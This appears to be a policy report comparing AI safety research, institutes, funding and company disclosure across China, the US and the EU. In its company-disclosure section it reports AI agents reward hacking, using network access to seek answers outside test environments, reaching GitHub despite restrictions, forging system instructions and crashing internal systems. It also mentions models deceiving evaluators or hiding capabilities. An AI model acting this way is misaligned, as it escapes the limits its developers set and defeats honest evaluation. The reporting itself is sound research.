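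Article age explains some of the remaining difference. If output grew steadily in both countries, the average Chinese article in the latest edition is about half a year younger than the average American one. If both had collected citations at the same constant rate until the start of 2026, American articles would average about 18% more citations. They have 35% more, so age may account for around half of the gap. ETO corrects for age when it selects the top-cited articles, because it ranks articles within each year, but not when it averages their citations.

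Citation counts also vary by subject. In ETO's second edition, the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. A widely cited capability paper that the classifier mislabels as safety research could badly distort the averages.

### Citing one's own country

Researchers everywhere tend to cite work from their own country, so a country with many researchers has a large domestic audience. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, studied citations to 3.75 million articles in 461 leading science journals. They defined home bias as the share of a country's citations that come from home, minus the country's share of the world's publications:

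- China: 57.2% − 14.9% = 42.3 percentage points
- United States: 37.1% − 21.2% = 15.9 percentage points

To adjust for this bias, they discounted home citations to match the publication share. This is the same as multiplying a country's total citations by one minus its home bias, which cuts China's total from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million. China then drops from second in the world to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

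If the same biases applied to safety research, the American lead in citations per article would grow from about 1.4 to 2.0. But these journals cover 20 fields of science, and nobody has measured home bias in safety research separately.

Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They randomly rewired the citations in a network of about 45 million papers, keeping each paper's publication year and its numbers of references and citations, to estimate what share of a country's citations would come from home if nationality played no part. Over half of the citations to Chinese papers came from China, but the ratio of actual to expected home citations was relatively low among the five countries studied, and it was falling.

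The two studies disagree partly because one subtracts the expected share of home citations from the actual share, while the other divides the actual share by the expected share. If a country's expected share rises from 5% to 20% and its actual share from 30% to 60%, the difference grows from 25 to 40 percentage points, but the ratio falls from 6 to 3. The difference is more useful for judging how much home citations inflate a total, and the ratio for judging how strongly researchers prefer domestic work.

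But Deng and colleagues probably have the better benchmark. Qiu and colleagues' main figure uses publication shares for all of 2000–2021, but China's share was much higher in the later years, when many of the citing papers appeared. Their 42.3 points may therefore be too high. Another study, *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas* (2024), found that Chinese researchers' preference for Chinese work rose sharply after 2010, so the trend is still disputed.

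Domestic citations can also be deserved. Deng and colleagues point out that researchers in a country that leads a field will naturally cite a lot of domestic work. But Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a strong home bias, domestic citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic.

Foreign researchers' citation habits, by contrast, may lower China's figures. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, analysed 39 million publications from all fields, allowing for distance and for how much each city publishes. Other countries cited Chinese work less than the model predicted and American work more. Chinese researchers cited American work readily, but American researchers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. Removing all home citations would therefore not give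 a neutral ranking. It would also remove citations by the large American research community from the United States' total while still counting them for other countries.

### Two research communities in AI

The same division appears within AI. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) traced the references in NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021. American papers made up 60% of the sample but received only 34% of the citations made by Chinese papers. Chinese papers made up 34% of the sample and received 9% of the citations made by American papers. American authors cited European papers more often than Chinese ones, even though the sample had about six times as many Chinese papers as European ones.

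The sample's make-up is an imperfect benchmark because many of the cited papers were older or came from outside NeurIPS. Comparing the American papers with the Chinese ones avoids this problem. American papers cited American work about 4.6 times as often as Chinese work (41% to 9%), while the ratio for Chinese papers was 1.6 (34% to 21%). The two groups had different reading habits, but American work influenced both more than Chinese work did.

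Zhao and colleagues kept only 1,792 of 9,460 papers after removing those with missing author data, large multinational companies or authors from more than one region. Removing international collaborations probably made the split between regions look wider. Some of the split also reflects different interests. For example, Zhao and colleagues note that American researchers, unlike Chinese ones, were prominent at fairness conferences.

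More recent work suggests that the separation has continued. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compared the number of citations and joint papers between countries with the number that each country's overall activity would predict. It used nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, along with later papers that cited them. Citations and joint papers between China and the United States grew in number but fell further below the predicted level over time. Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while France and Italy moved closer to both.

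A German safety paper may therefore be more likely than an equally good Chinese one to reach American readers. None of this research examines safety papers separately, but which safety articles rank in the top 10% by citations depends on the same citing habits.

### Acceptance at leading conferences

Conference acceptance is known sooner than citation counts, because reviewers judge a paper before it appears. ICLR (2026) reported accepting 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. The available national figures for the conference cover all AI research, not safety research specifically.

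In *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*, a South China Morning Post article from May 2026, Ling described an analysis of these papers by the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy. The analysis used full counting by institution, and mainland China had about 44% of the total for the top 50 institutions, the United States 32% and Hong Kong 7.7%. These shares leave out papers from all smaller institutions, so they don't show that China contributed over half of all papers at the conference, as some social media users concluded after adding Hong Kong's share to the mainland's.

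The South China Morning Post also reported Lopushanskyy's fractional count by institution. The third and fourth rows below come from AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026), which compared ordinary papers, presented as posters, with the 4% that the conference selected for talks.

| Measure at ICLR 2026 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Full count, top 50 institutions | 44% | 32% |
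| Fractional count | 28.1% | 28.3% |
| Author affiliations, posters | about 40% | about 30% |
| Author affiliations, talks | about 30% | about 40% |

Chinese institutions have a large share of the accepted papers, but whether they lead depends on the measure. Tsinghua took part in 332 papers and was the first author's institution on 174 of them. The American lead in talks may reflect better papers or reviewers' preferences, and these figures can't separate the two. Judging whether Chinese papers had a better chance of acceptance would also require the number of submissions from each country.

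There is no comparable figure for the EU. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reported that its members and other affiliated authors appeared on 11.1% of the accepted papers. This is not the EU's share, because many researchers in the EU don't belong to the network. At NeurIPS 2025, *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs, none of them European.

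China's strength at ICLR does not imply equal strength in safety. If China and the United States had the same number of papers there, and safety made up 1.5% of the Chinese papers and 4.5% of the American ones, as in ETO's latest figures, American safety papers would outnumber Chinese ones three to one. The real ratio could be quite different, because ETO's figures include many applied papers that would never appear at ICLR. Researchers could calculate it from Lopushanskyy's dataset and the 2026 conference study's safety labels for the same conference, both of which are public.

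### References closer to use

A citation in another paper shows influence on researchers. A reference in a technical standard or a system card comes closer to showing influence on practice. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's risks and test results. If it reports a score on a published safety test, for instance, the developer must have run the test.

Another possible measure is to take the papers cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and assign them to countries by their authors' affiliations. The report reviews research for policymakers on the risks of general-purpose AI. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU, nominated the members of its advisory panel.

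None of the studies discussed here compares countries by references in standards, system cards or the *International AI Safety Report*, and such a comparison would have its own biases. The report's 2026 edition focuses on frontier AI risks and leaves out bias and privacy, so it is less likely to cite European work on those subjects. Most of its writers work at North American or European institutions, and only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, is from a Chinese organisation. If they favour familiar research as other authors do, Chinese papers would be under-represented. Counting references in system cards would miss any method that a company uses without citing its source. In all three kinds of document, a paper that documents a risk would count as much as one that offers a safeguard unless the analyst read each reference in context.

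## Comparing institutes, staff and funding

A count of papers can miss important work by AI safety institutes. Their staff may test an unreleased model and show the results only to the developer, or spend a year drafting a technical standard. Comparing institutes captures some of this work, but institutes with the same label may do different things. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that ten jurisdictions had launched AI safety institutes by February 2025. Some focused on immediate problems such as privacy and bias, and others on catastrophic risks.

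### Four functions

It is safer to compare institutes by function. They perform four main ones:

- research, such as finding better ways to detect deception in a model
- model testing, such as checking whether a particular model can help a novice launch a cyberattack
- standards, meaning agreed rules for building or testing AI systems
- international representation, meaning talks and joint work with other countries' institutes

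*Chinese AISI Counterparts* treats research and testing as one function, but there is good reason to separate them. Any university can research test methods on public models, while testing an unreleased model requires the developer's agreement or legal authority.

The functions also differ in cost. IFP, an American think tank, estimated what a fully funded American institute would spend on each group of tasks. It put developing evaluations and standards at $24.6 million a year, and monitoring the field and running the tests at $13.7 million. Together, these made up nearly three-quarters of the total, excluding compute, contractors and support staff. Sharing findings, coordinating with industry and taking part in international standards bodies came to $10.2 million. A body that mainly represents its country abroad therefore needs much less money than one that tests models.

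The table uses the four functions to compare the main bodies in China, the United States and the European Union. A dash means an entry is missing, not that it is zero, and the body may well publish the figure.

| Body | Research | Model testing | Standards | International representation | Staff | Yearly budget | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | $10–15 million | Relies on voluntary agreements |
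| AI Office (EU) | Mainly funds it | Yes | Codes of practice | Yes | Over 140 planned in 2024 | – | Can demand documents and evaluate models; the Commission can fine |
| INESIA (France) | Through members | Through members | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| CnAISDA (China) | Through members | Through members | Promotes them | Yes | None of its own (2025) | None of its own (2025) | None known |
| CAICT (China) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Companies register for its tests |
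| Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited | – | – | None known |
| TC260 (China) | Not its role | Not its role | Yes | Not its role | – | – | Writes national standards |

A "yes" means only that a body does some work of that kind. Testing at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, includes checks on "public order and morality".

### The American center

The American institute began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about it use the older name.

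Sources give at least three figures for CAISI's current budget. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, gives $10 million, out of $55 million for AI work at CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the official source, gives $11.0 million. IFP estimated $15 million because it added half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which was spread over two years. Using NIST's whole AI budget instead of CAISI's share would give a figure more than five times the $10 million.

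The administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28.0 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports on a bill that would establish the center in law. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) describes another that would give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The center cannot yet spend any of the proposed money.

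These sources do not give CAISI's headcount, but its budget sets a rough limit. IFP assumed each employee would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the center bought no compute and hired no contractors. Staff on loan from other agencies could raise the number.

The center also has less capacity than its budget suggests. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article on ABC News from November 2026, reports that the center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Someone counting only published test reports would see a sharp fall in American testing, although the center may still be testing models privately.

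Some of CAISI's work is not safety research. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI, including helping the American economy adopt AI and tracking competition with China. The same budget pays for a study of how quickly Chinese companies are catching up and a test for biological risks.

The UK is outside the EU, but its institute is a useful comparison. It began with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and over 100 full-time staff, according to Singer and colleagues. The Associated Press put the American center's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies that the UK now spends roughly $80 million. A large research community does not imply a large government institute, since the United States publishes far more safety papers than the UK but gives its center much less funding.

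### The EU's office and national bodies

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only body in the table whose work can lead directly to a fine. Under the AI Act, it can require documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. The Commission can then fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers, so the Office has had little time to use them.

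When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned more than 140 staff in five units, one for AI safety and the others for matters such as compliance, innovation and robotics. If the units had been equal in size, the safety unit would have had about 28 people. CAISI could afford about 43 staff, far fewer than the whole Office but more than that estimate for the safety unit. Neither comparison is fair, because CAISI's staff also have other duties.

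France's institute, INESIA, is a network of existing organisations. Singer and colleagues note that its launch announcement in January 2025 did not discuss whether advanced AI might be difficult to control. France and the EU both belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, so a count of its members includes France twice.

Other national bodies in the EU are mainly regulators. Spain's AI supervision agency, for example, enforces rules on particular uses of AI. Counting it as a research institute would require also counting the regulators in other member states and China's internet regulator, and the total would then measure law enforcement more than research.

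### Why CnAISDA misleads a simple count

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that the existing institutes left China out of their network when they formed it, and that CnAISDA was meant to get China included in international discussions.

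The Chinese name means "network", which is more accurate than "association". Its founding members include:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which are both under the industry ministry

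China has one institute, the same as the United States, if CnAISDA is counted as a single body. It has at least eight if each member is counted separately, and none if an institute must have its own staff. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that CnAISDA did not appear to have dedicated staff, research teams or a budget, and that it was not set up to test models. They suggest that the network structure let the government avoid choosing among rival institutions. Several groups had been competing for the role, and some had put up websites on which they claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

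There is little sign that CnAISDA has since gained its own staff or budget. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published later in 2025, still described it as having neither, but that article shares its authors with the June paper and so is not independent confirmation. The best recent evidence is the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), an account of a workshop that CnAISDA organised in July 2026. The account calls CnAISDA a "collaborative network" and says CnAISDA will advance research on safety evaluation, but the evaluation work presented at the workshop came from teams at Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA could be coordinating tests in private, although nothing in the account suggests it.

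In China, CnAISDA's members and other state bodies do most of the model testing. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published an analysis of severe risks from Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, according to AI Frontiers, so the testing methods of China and the UK are more alike than their institutions.

CAICT's plans are broader than its published results. Its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, but AI Safety in China notes that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these new risks. In 2025, CAICT published results only on hallucinations and the security of coding models. It also does not name the systems it tests, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular developer improved. Companies volunteer for the tests,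 partly because a good score helps them sell their products.

Other testers are not on CnAISDA's list of founders. The city of Beijing opened a testing centre in March 2026 (Beijing government, *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated*, 2026). In May, China's computer emergency response team announced a programme of AI cybersecurity tests under the guidance of several agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*, 2026). The internet regulator, which is also not on the list, has the strongest power over Chinese developers and can stop a public chatbot from launching.

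TC260, the standards committee, isn't on the list either. In March 2026 it set up WG9, a working group on AI safety. A special group for emerging technologies had previously handled most of this work, along with subjects such as quantum computing. WG9's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, safeguards and the protection of personal data.

The same people often lead several of these bodies. AI Frontiers names seven leaders of CnAISDA, and WG9 has a chair and four vice-chairs. Ten people hold these 12 positions, because Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT are in both groups. If the leaders of their home institutions were also counted, each of them would be counted three times.

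The American figures may soon have a similar problem. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to transfer three senior officials from the center to the White House. If both offices listed them, the combined count of government safety officials would be three too high.

### Public research grants

Governments fund AI safety research through university grants as well as institutes, and the large research programmes rarely report their safety grants separately.

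In the United States, the National Science Foundation describes itself in *Super Intelligence* as a major federal funder of AI research, but most of that research is not about safety. In 2023 it announced $10.9 million in awards through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme specifically for safety. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, helped pay for the programme. Counting the whole programme as public funding and Open Philanthropy's contribution as charitable funding would therefore count some of the money twice.

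Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, began with a budget of €95.5 billion for 2021–2027, but this covers every field from cancer to farming, so it far overstates EU funding for AI safety. Counting only the programme's safety projects would understate that funding, because member states also have their own research funders.

China's National Natural Science Foundation has a research plan for "explainable" and "generalisable" AI methods. Explainability is on ETO's list of safety topics, but methods that generalise better may mainly make AI more capable. Separating safety work from capabilities work is therefore the same problem for grants as for papers. Outside such grants, the state also pays for much of the work at institutions such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, from budgets that include building models.

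A better estimate would start from individual projects. For example, if the EU gives €4 million to a four-year project on medical AI and a quarter of the work concerns safety, the safety funding is €250,000 a year. If a partner in Switzerland receives a fifth of that, €200,000 a year stays in the EU. Public databases of American and European grants allow this kind of calculation, but an analyst has to judge the safety share of each project from a short description. An error on one large grant can change the total more than errors on dozens of small ones.

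### Philanthropy and Chinese law

One author, writing in ChinaTalk in October 2026, estimates that Western philanthropists give $250–600 million a year to AI safety, which is 25 to 60 times CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Even if the true figure is well below that range, comparing only government budgets would leave out most of the money for independent safety work in the West. The author predicts that the total will pass $1 billion in 2027 if Anthropic and OpenAI go public and make more potential donors rich.

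The estimate covers "the West", so it does not show how much comes from the United States or the EU. American foundations also support groups in Europe. These grants are American if classified by donor and European if classified by recipient, and only the recipient gives much indication of where the research takes place.

ChinaTalk attributes the lack of independent funding in China largely to two laws from 2016. One of them, the Charity Law, requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wants private donations for education, health and poverty relief, but it does not want charities to become an independent source of political organisation.

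The Overseas NGO Law may matter even more. It requires foreign nonprofits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the oversight of the public-security authorities. Shawn Shieh, a researcher whom ChinaTalk cites, found that many Chinese nonprofits received 80–90% of their funding from abroad before the law, but 80–90% from Chinese sources within a few years. A Western foundation therefore cannot simply fund a Chinese equivalent of the nonprofits it supports at home.

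China's charitable sector is also much smaller. American charities received $557 billion in 2023, 27 times the roughly $21 billion that Chinese charities received, although American billionaires hold only about four times as much wealth as Chinese ones. Companies provided 77% of Chinese donations but only 7% of American ones. ChinaTalk also found that corruption scandals had made people reluctant to give.

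These figures help to explain why China has few independent safety organisations. They give weaker support to ChinaTalk's broader claim that the main obstacle is material rather than ideological. About 10% of Chinese donations, roughly $2.1 billion, went to scientific research. Even 1% of that would provide $21 million a year for AI safety, so the money exists. Donors may avoid the subject because the law encourages them to support state-approved causes. If so, official priorities are part of the obstacle, and loosening the rules on charities might not be enough to change where donors give.

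### Safety careers in China

The shortage of independent money limits who can work on safety full time in China. ChinaTalk's author met many ambitious people in Beijing who wanted to do so, but says that graduates who care about AI risk are still expected to find a "real" job eventually. The author describes safety as a potentially well-paid career in San Francisco, Washington or London and as "more of a hobby" in China. This account is based on one person's experience, not a survey of jobs or salaries.

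The few posts in state bodies tend to go to people with established credentials. Some Chinese companies that sell safety services offer another route, though mostly for work that customers will pay for. In a small sign of growth, Concordia AI announced in spring 2026 that seven people would join its team over the following months.

ETO counted 6,772 Chinese safety articles for 2019–2024, but people who write safety articles need not be full-time safety researchers. A computer vision professor can publish a paper on robustness one year and one on a more accurate model the next, so China can produce this many articles with so few safety careers.

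Analysts can account for part-time safety work by counting full-time equivalents. Ten academics who each spend a fifth of their time on safety add up to two full-time researchers. Counting only people with "safety" in their job titles would miss all ten, while counting everyone who has written a safety paper would treat all ten as full-time. Counting by job title probably puts China at a greater disadvantage, because so much of its safety research happens at institutions with a wider purpose. Company safety teams need a separate count in all three places.

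### Converting money into research

Institutes with equal budgets can employ different numbers of people because staff costs differ between countries. For example, $7 million a year pays for 20 employees if each costs $350,000, but 70 if each costs $100,000.

Where institutes publish their staff numbers and computing capacity, it is better to compare each separately than to compare budgets adjusted for purchasing power parity, an exchange rate at which the same basket of goods costs the same in both countries. Economists often use this adjustment to account for price differences between countries, but it is too crude here. The basket reflects ordinary consumption, not the salaries of machine-learning researchers, and it has little to do with the price of advanced chips, which American export controls make harder to buy in China.

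Funding totals that count pledges could also include money that never arrived. The United States promised $11 million to the international network of institutes, but $3.8 million of it was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration then largely dismantled.

Analysts sometimes compare spending as a share of the government's budget instead. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share that the UK spends on its institute. That seems too high. US federal spending is roughly four times UK public spending, and the UK institute's budget is about $80 million, so the equivalent would be nearer $320 million. Even a correct share would indicate priority better than capacity, because testing a model costs about the same for a large government as for a small one.

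## Accounting for safety work inside companies

Only a developer can study a model during training or test it before outsiders have access, so companies do some safety work that no university or public institute could do without their help. They also choose how much of it to publish. An engineer who finds that a model cheats on its tests might write a conference paper, a blog post or a paragraph in the model's system card, or might fix the problem and tell nobody outside the company. ETO would probably count only the paper, although the research might be the same in all four cases.

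This distorts a comparison between countries if their companies have different publishing habits, or if one country has more large developers than another.

### Papers with company authors

The Emerging Technology Observatory lists the ten companies with the most safety articles for 2019–2024.

| Company | Country | Safety articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably Google | United States | 363 | 199.5 |
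| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 99.7 |
| IBM | United States | 241 | 45.0 |
| Amazon | United States | 194 | 59.0 |
| Tencent | China | 162 | 73.6 |
| Alibaba | China | 125 | 77.9 |
| Meta | United States | 124 | 70.5 |
| Bosch | Germany | 93 | 59.6 |
| Nvidia | United States | 83 | 61.2 |
| Baidu | China | 76 | 63.1 |

The first entry is probably Google because Google led ETO's first ranking of institutions by top-cited articles and appears nowhere else in this list.

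The six American companies have 3.7 times as many articles as the three Chinese ones, while the ratio for all safety articles is about 1.75. Large companies therefore account for a larger share of the American total (about 11%) than of the Chinese total (about 5%). These percentages leave out smaller companies and count a paper by two listed companies twice. Company papers explain little of the overall American lead, since removing all the listed companies' articles from both national totals would lower the ratio only to 1.64.

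The articles that are probably Google's received about 13% of all citations to American safety articles. Among these large companies, the American advantage in citations comes from Google alone, since the other five American companies average 71 citations per article, slightly below the three Chinese companies' 73.

OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral are missing from the list, so ETO found at most 76 articles from each. It found more from Bosch, an engineering company, probably partly because its broad definition covers the reliability of systems such as self-driving cars.

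In the 2026 conference study, a company's total depends on whether the count includes every safety paper it appears on or only those it led. Google DeepMind appears on 107 but led only 42. OpenAI appears on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The study credited a company with leading a paper only if its own authors led the work, but it was less strict with nonprofits and academic institutes, so the companies' totals for led papers may be too low. Assigning papers to countries also requires a choice, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner. The study searched for a chosen list of safety organisations and funders, so a low figure for a Chinese developer would be weak evidence that it does little safety work.

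Unpublished company work is unlikely to reverse ETO's ranking. To match the American total, Chinese companies would need about 5,000 unpublished article-sized pieces of research, even if American companies had none. That is 14 times what Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu published. Unpublished work could affect a count of frontier safety papers much more. Concordia AI's 2024 survey found Chinese papers of this kind appearing at a rate of about 180 a year, so a few dozen unpublished studies would noticeably change the count.

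### Blog posts and technical reports

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to include work that companies publish on their own websites. It collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A language model estimated from each title how likely the piece was to be about safety. The estimated share of safety work rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell at Anthropic.

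The analysis acknowledges that the fall may only mean that Anthropic's product teams began to publish more. It also rounded each estimate to a yes or a no, so ten titles with a 40% chance each of being safety work would count as zero safety pieces instead of the expected four. A larger problem is that it counted publications, which can represent different amounts of work. A post on a company's front page may announce a year's work, while a paper in an index may be one of several from the same project. The analysis covered no Chinese or EU companies, partly because other developers keep less tidy archives.

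Chinese developers disclose some safety findings in the technical papers that accompany their models. In 2026, Alex Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed these papers in his newsletter AI Under Heaven for reports of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task without doing what its developers intended. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek reported that their AI agents had used the network access in their test environments to look for answers outside them. DeepSeek also reported that its model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub despite restrictions, tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems.

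Most definitions of safety research would include a study of such behaviour, but a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts would probably miss one that takes up a few paragraphs of a paper about a new model. It might also misclassify a June 2026 paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, which looks like capability research because it is about how to reward coding agents reliably. The team concludes that reward hacking is inevitable when developers keep optimising towards an imperfect objective.

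Technical papers can also leave things out. Moonshot reported that its Kimi K3 model had sometimes crashed the company's systems during training, but did not mention that the model tended to look for answers outside its test environment. The American start-up Frontier Security found this tendency in August 2026, when K3 went straight to GitHub from a badly configured test environment. Z.ai removed a public list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

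Colville adds that China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic have described several incidents involving their agents. Some of the difference in what outsiders know about Chinese and American companies therefore comes from company policy and political pressure.

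Outsiders sometimes publish safety test results that a developer has not. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no cyber benchmark results for GLM-5.2. CAISI ran such tests itself and judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) at the time of its release. The best published evidence on the cyber risk from this Chinese model therefore comes from American research.

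### Test results for 857 Chinese releases

The 3.6% disclosure rate that SemiAnalysis reported in October 2026 covers models from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express gave the full totals:

| Releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All releases | 857 | 100% |
| With a published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
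| With such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some information about safety that didn't meet the firm's standard for a result.

According to the news site Arab48, SemiAnalysis searched the model cards, release notes and technical reports of 741 product models and 116 research models. It counted only numbers or substantive findings on subjects such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

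SemiAnalysis also did not count a result for a main model as a result for its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would have a disclosure rate of 10%, compared with 100% if it had released only that size. For this reason, SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their rates. The rule probably doesn't explain the low overall rate, which would still have been only 18% if each of the 31 results had covered five releases.

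The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This is better evidence of a weakness in Chinese disclosure than the 3.6% figure, which depends on how many small versions a company releases and gives an old research model the same weight as a leading chatbot.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies. A fair comparison would have to include their minor releases as well as their major launches, and apply the same rule about sizes and versions.

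### Tests without published results

Some of the 813 releases without disclosures must have been tested, since public chatbots in China have to pass the regulator's content tests before launch. DeepSeek says in a general document about its models that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but outsiders cannot connect this statement to a particular release. CAICT also planned to issue certificates after its voluntary evaluations in June and July 2026, according to ChinAI. A certificate published only on CAICT's website would not have been in the documents SemiAnalysis searched.

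When a company publishes no safety test results, readers can easily conclude that it ran no tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, published in December 2025, said that DeepSeek did not appear to have tested its v3.2 model for safety before release, because the system card mentioned no such tests. The article acknowledged that the company might have run tests and kept the results private, but still argued that the apparent negligence strengthened the case for American export controls on chips.

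Chinese law gives companies little reason to publish their safety work. According to SemiAnalysis, the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers of frontier models to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. China's latest AI safety framework warns that models might deceive evaluators or hide their capabilities, but it imposes no duties on companies whose models can do this.

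If a company runs a safety test but doesn't publish it, other researchers can't check it or reuse its method, and customers can't use it to choose a safer model. Of the 31 published results, 22 came out only after the model had launched.

### Grading nine companies on one scale

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) applies the same indicators to American, Chinese and European developers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, produced its summer 2026 grades in three steps:

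1. Staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, up to 3 June 2026. They used public documents, outside benchmarks, news reports and a survey of the companies.
2. Seven experts graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. They could give more weight to the indicators they considered most important.
3. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains.

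The table gives the overall scores and the grades in two of the domains.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (owner) | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D− | Yes |
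| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D−) | F | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D−) | F | C− | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 (F) | D− | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F | No |

The five American companies have an average score of 1.78, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But Anthropic and xAI are two points apart, almost twice the gap between the national averages, and xAI scored below two of the Chinese companies.

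The Chinese companies did worst where the evidence comes mostly from the developer. All three got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers. In the current harms domain, which includes four sets of benchmarks from outside researchers, Z.ai and Alibaba were only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. This tentatively suggests that poor disclosure accounts for part of the overall gap, but the domain also covers privacy, watermarking, safety incidents and military use.

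Chinese rules can also help. When the previous edition came out in December 2025, Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that reviewers had praised practices required by Beijing, such as content labelling and incident reporting. For the 2026 edition, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge the companies only by American and European customs.

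Some bias probably remains in the scoring. One indicator is whether a company reports to a G7 process, although China isn't a G7 member. Another is whether it answered the institute's own survey, so a company that didn't answer lost credit as well as the chance to supply missing evidence. A third is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, which partly tests its political views. Only one of the seven experts works at a Chinese institution, and none is listed with an institution in the EU.

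The index is also a poor measure of research output. Technical safety research is one of four indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would make up about 4% of the overall score. Most of the rest concerns how a company tests its models, governs itself and shares information.

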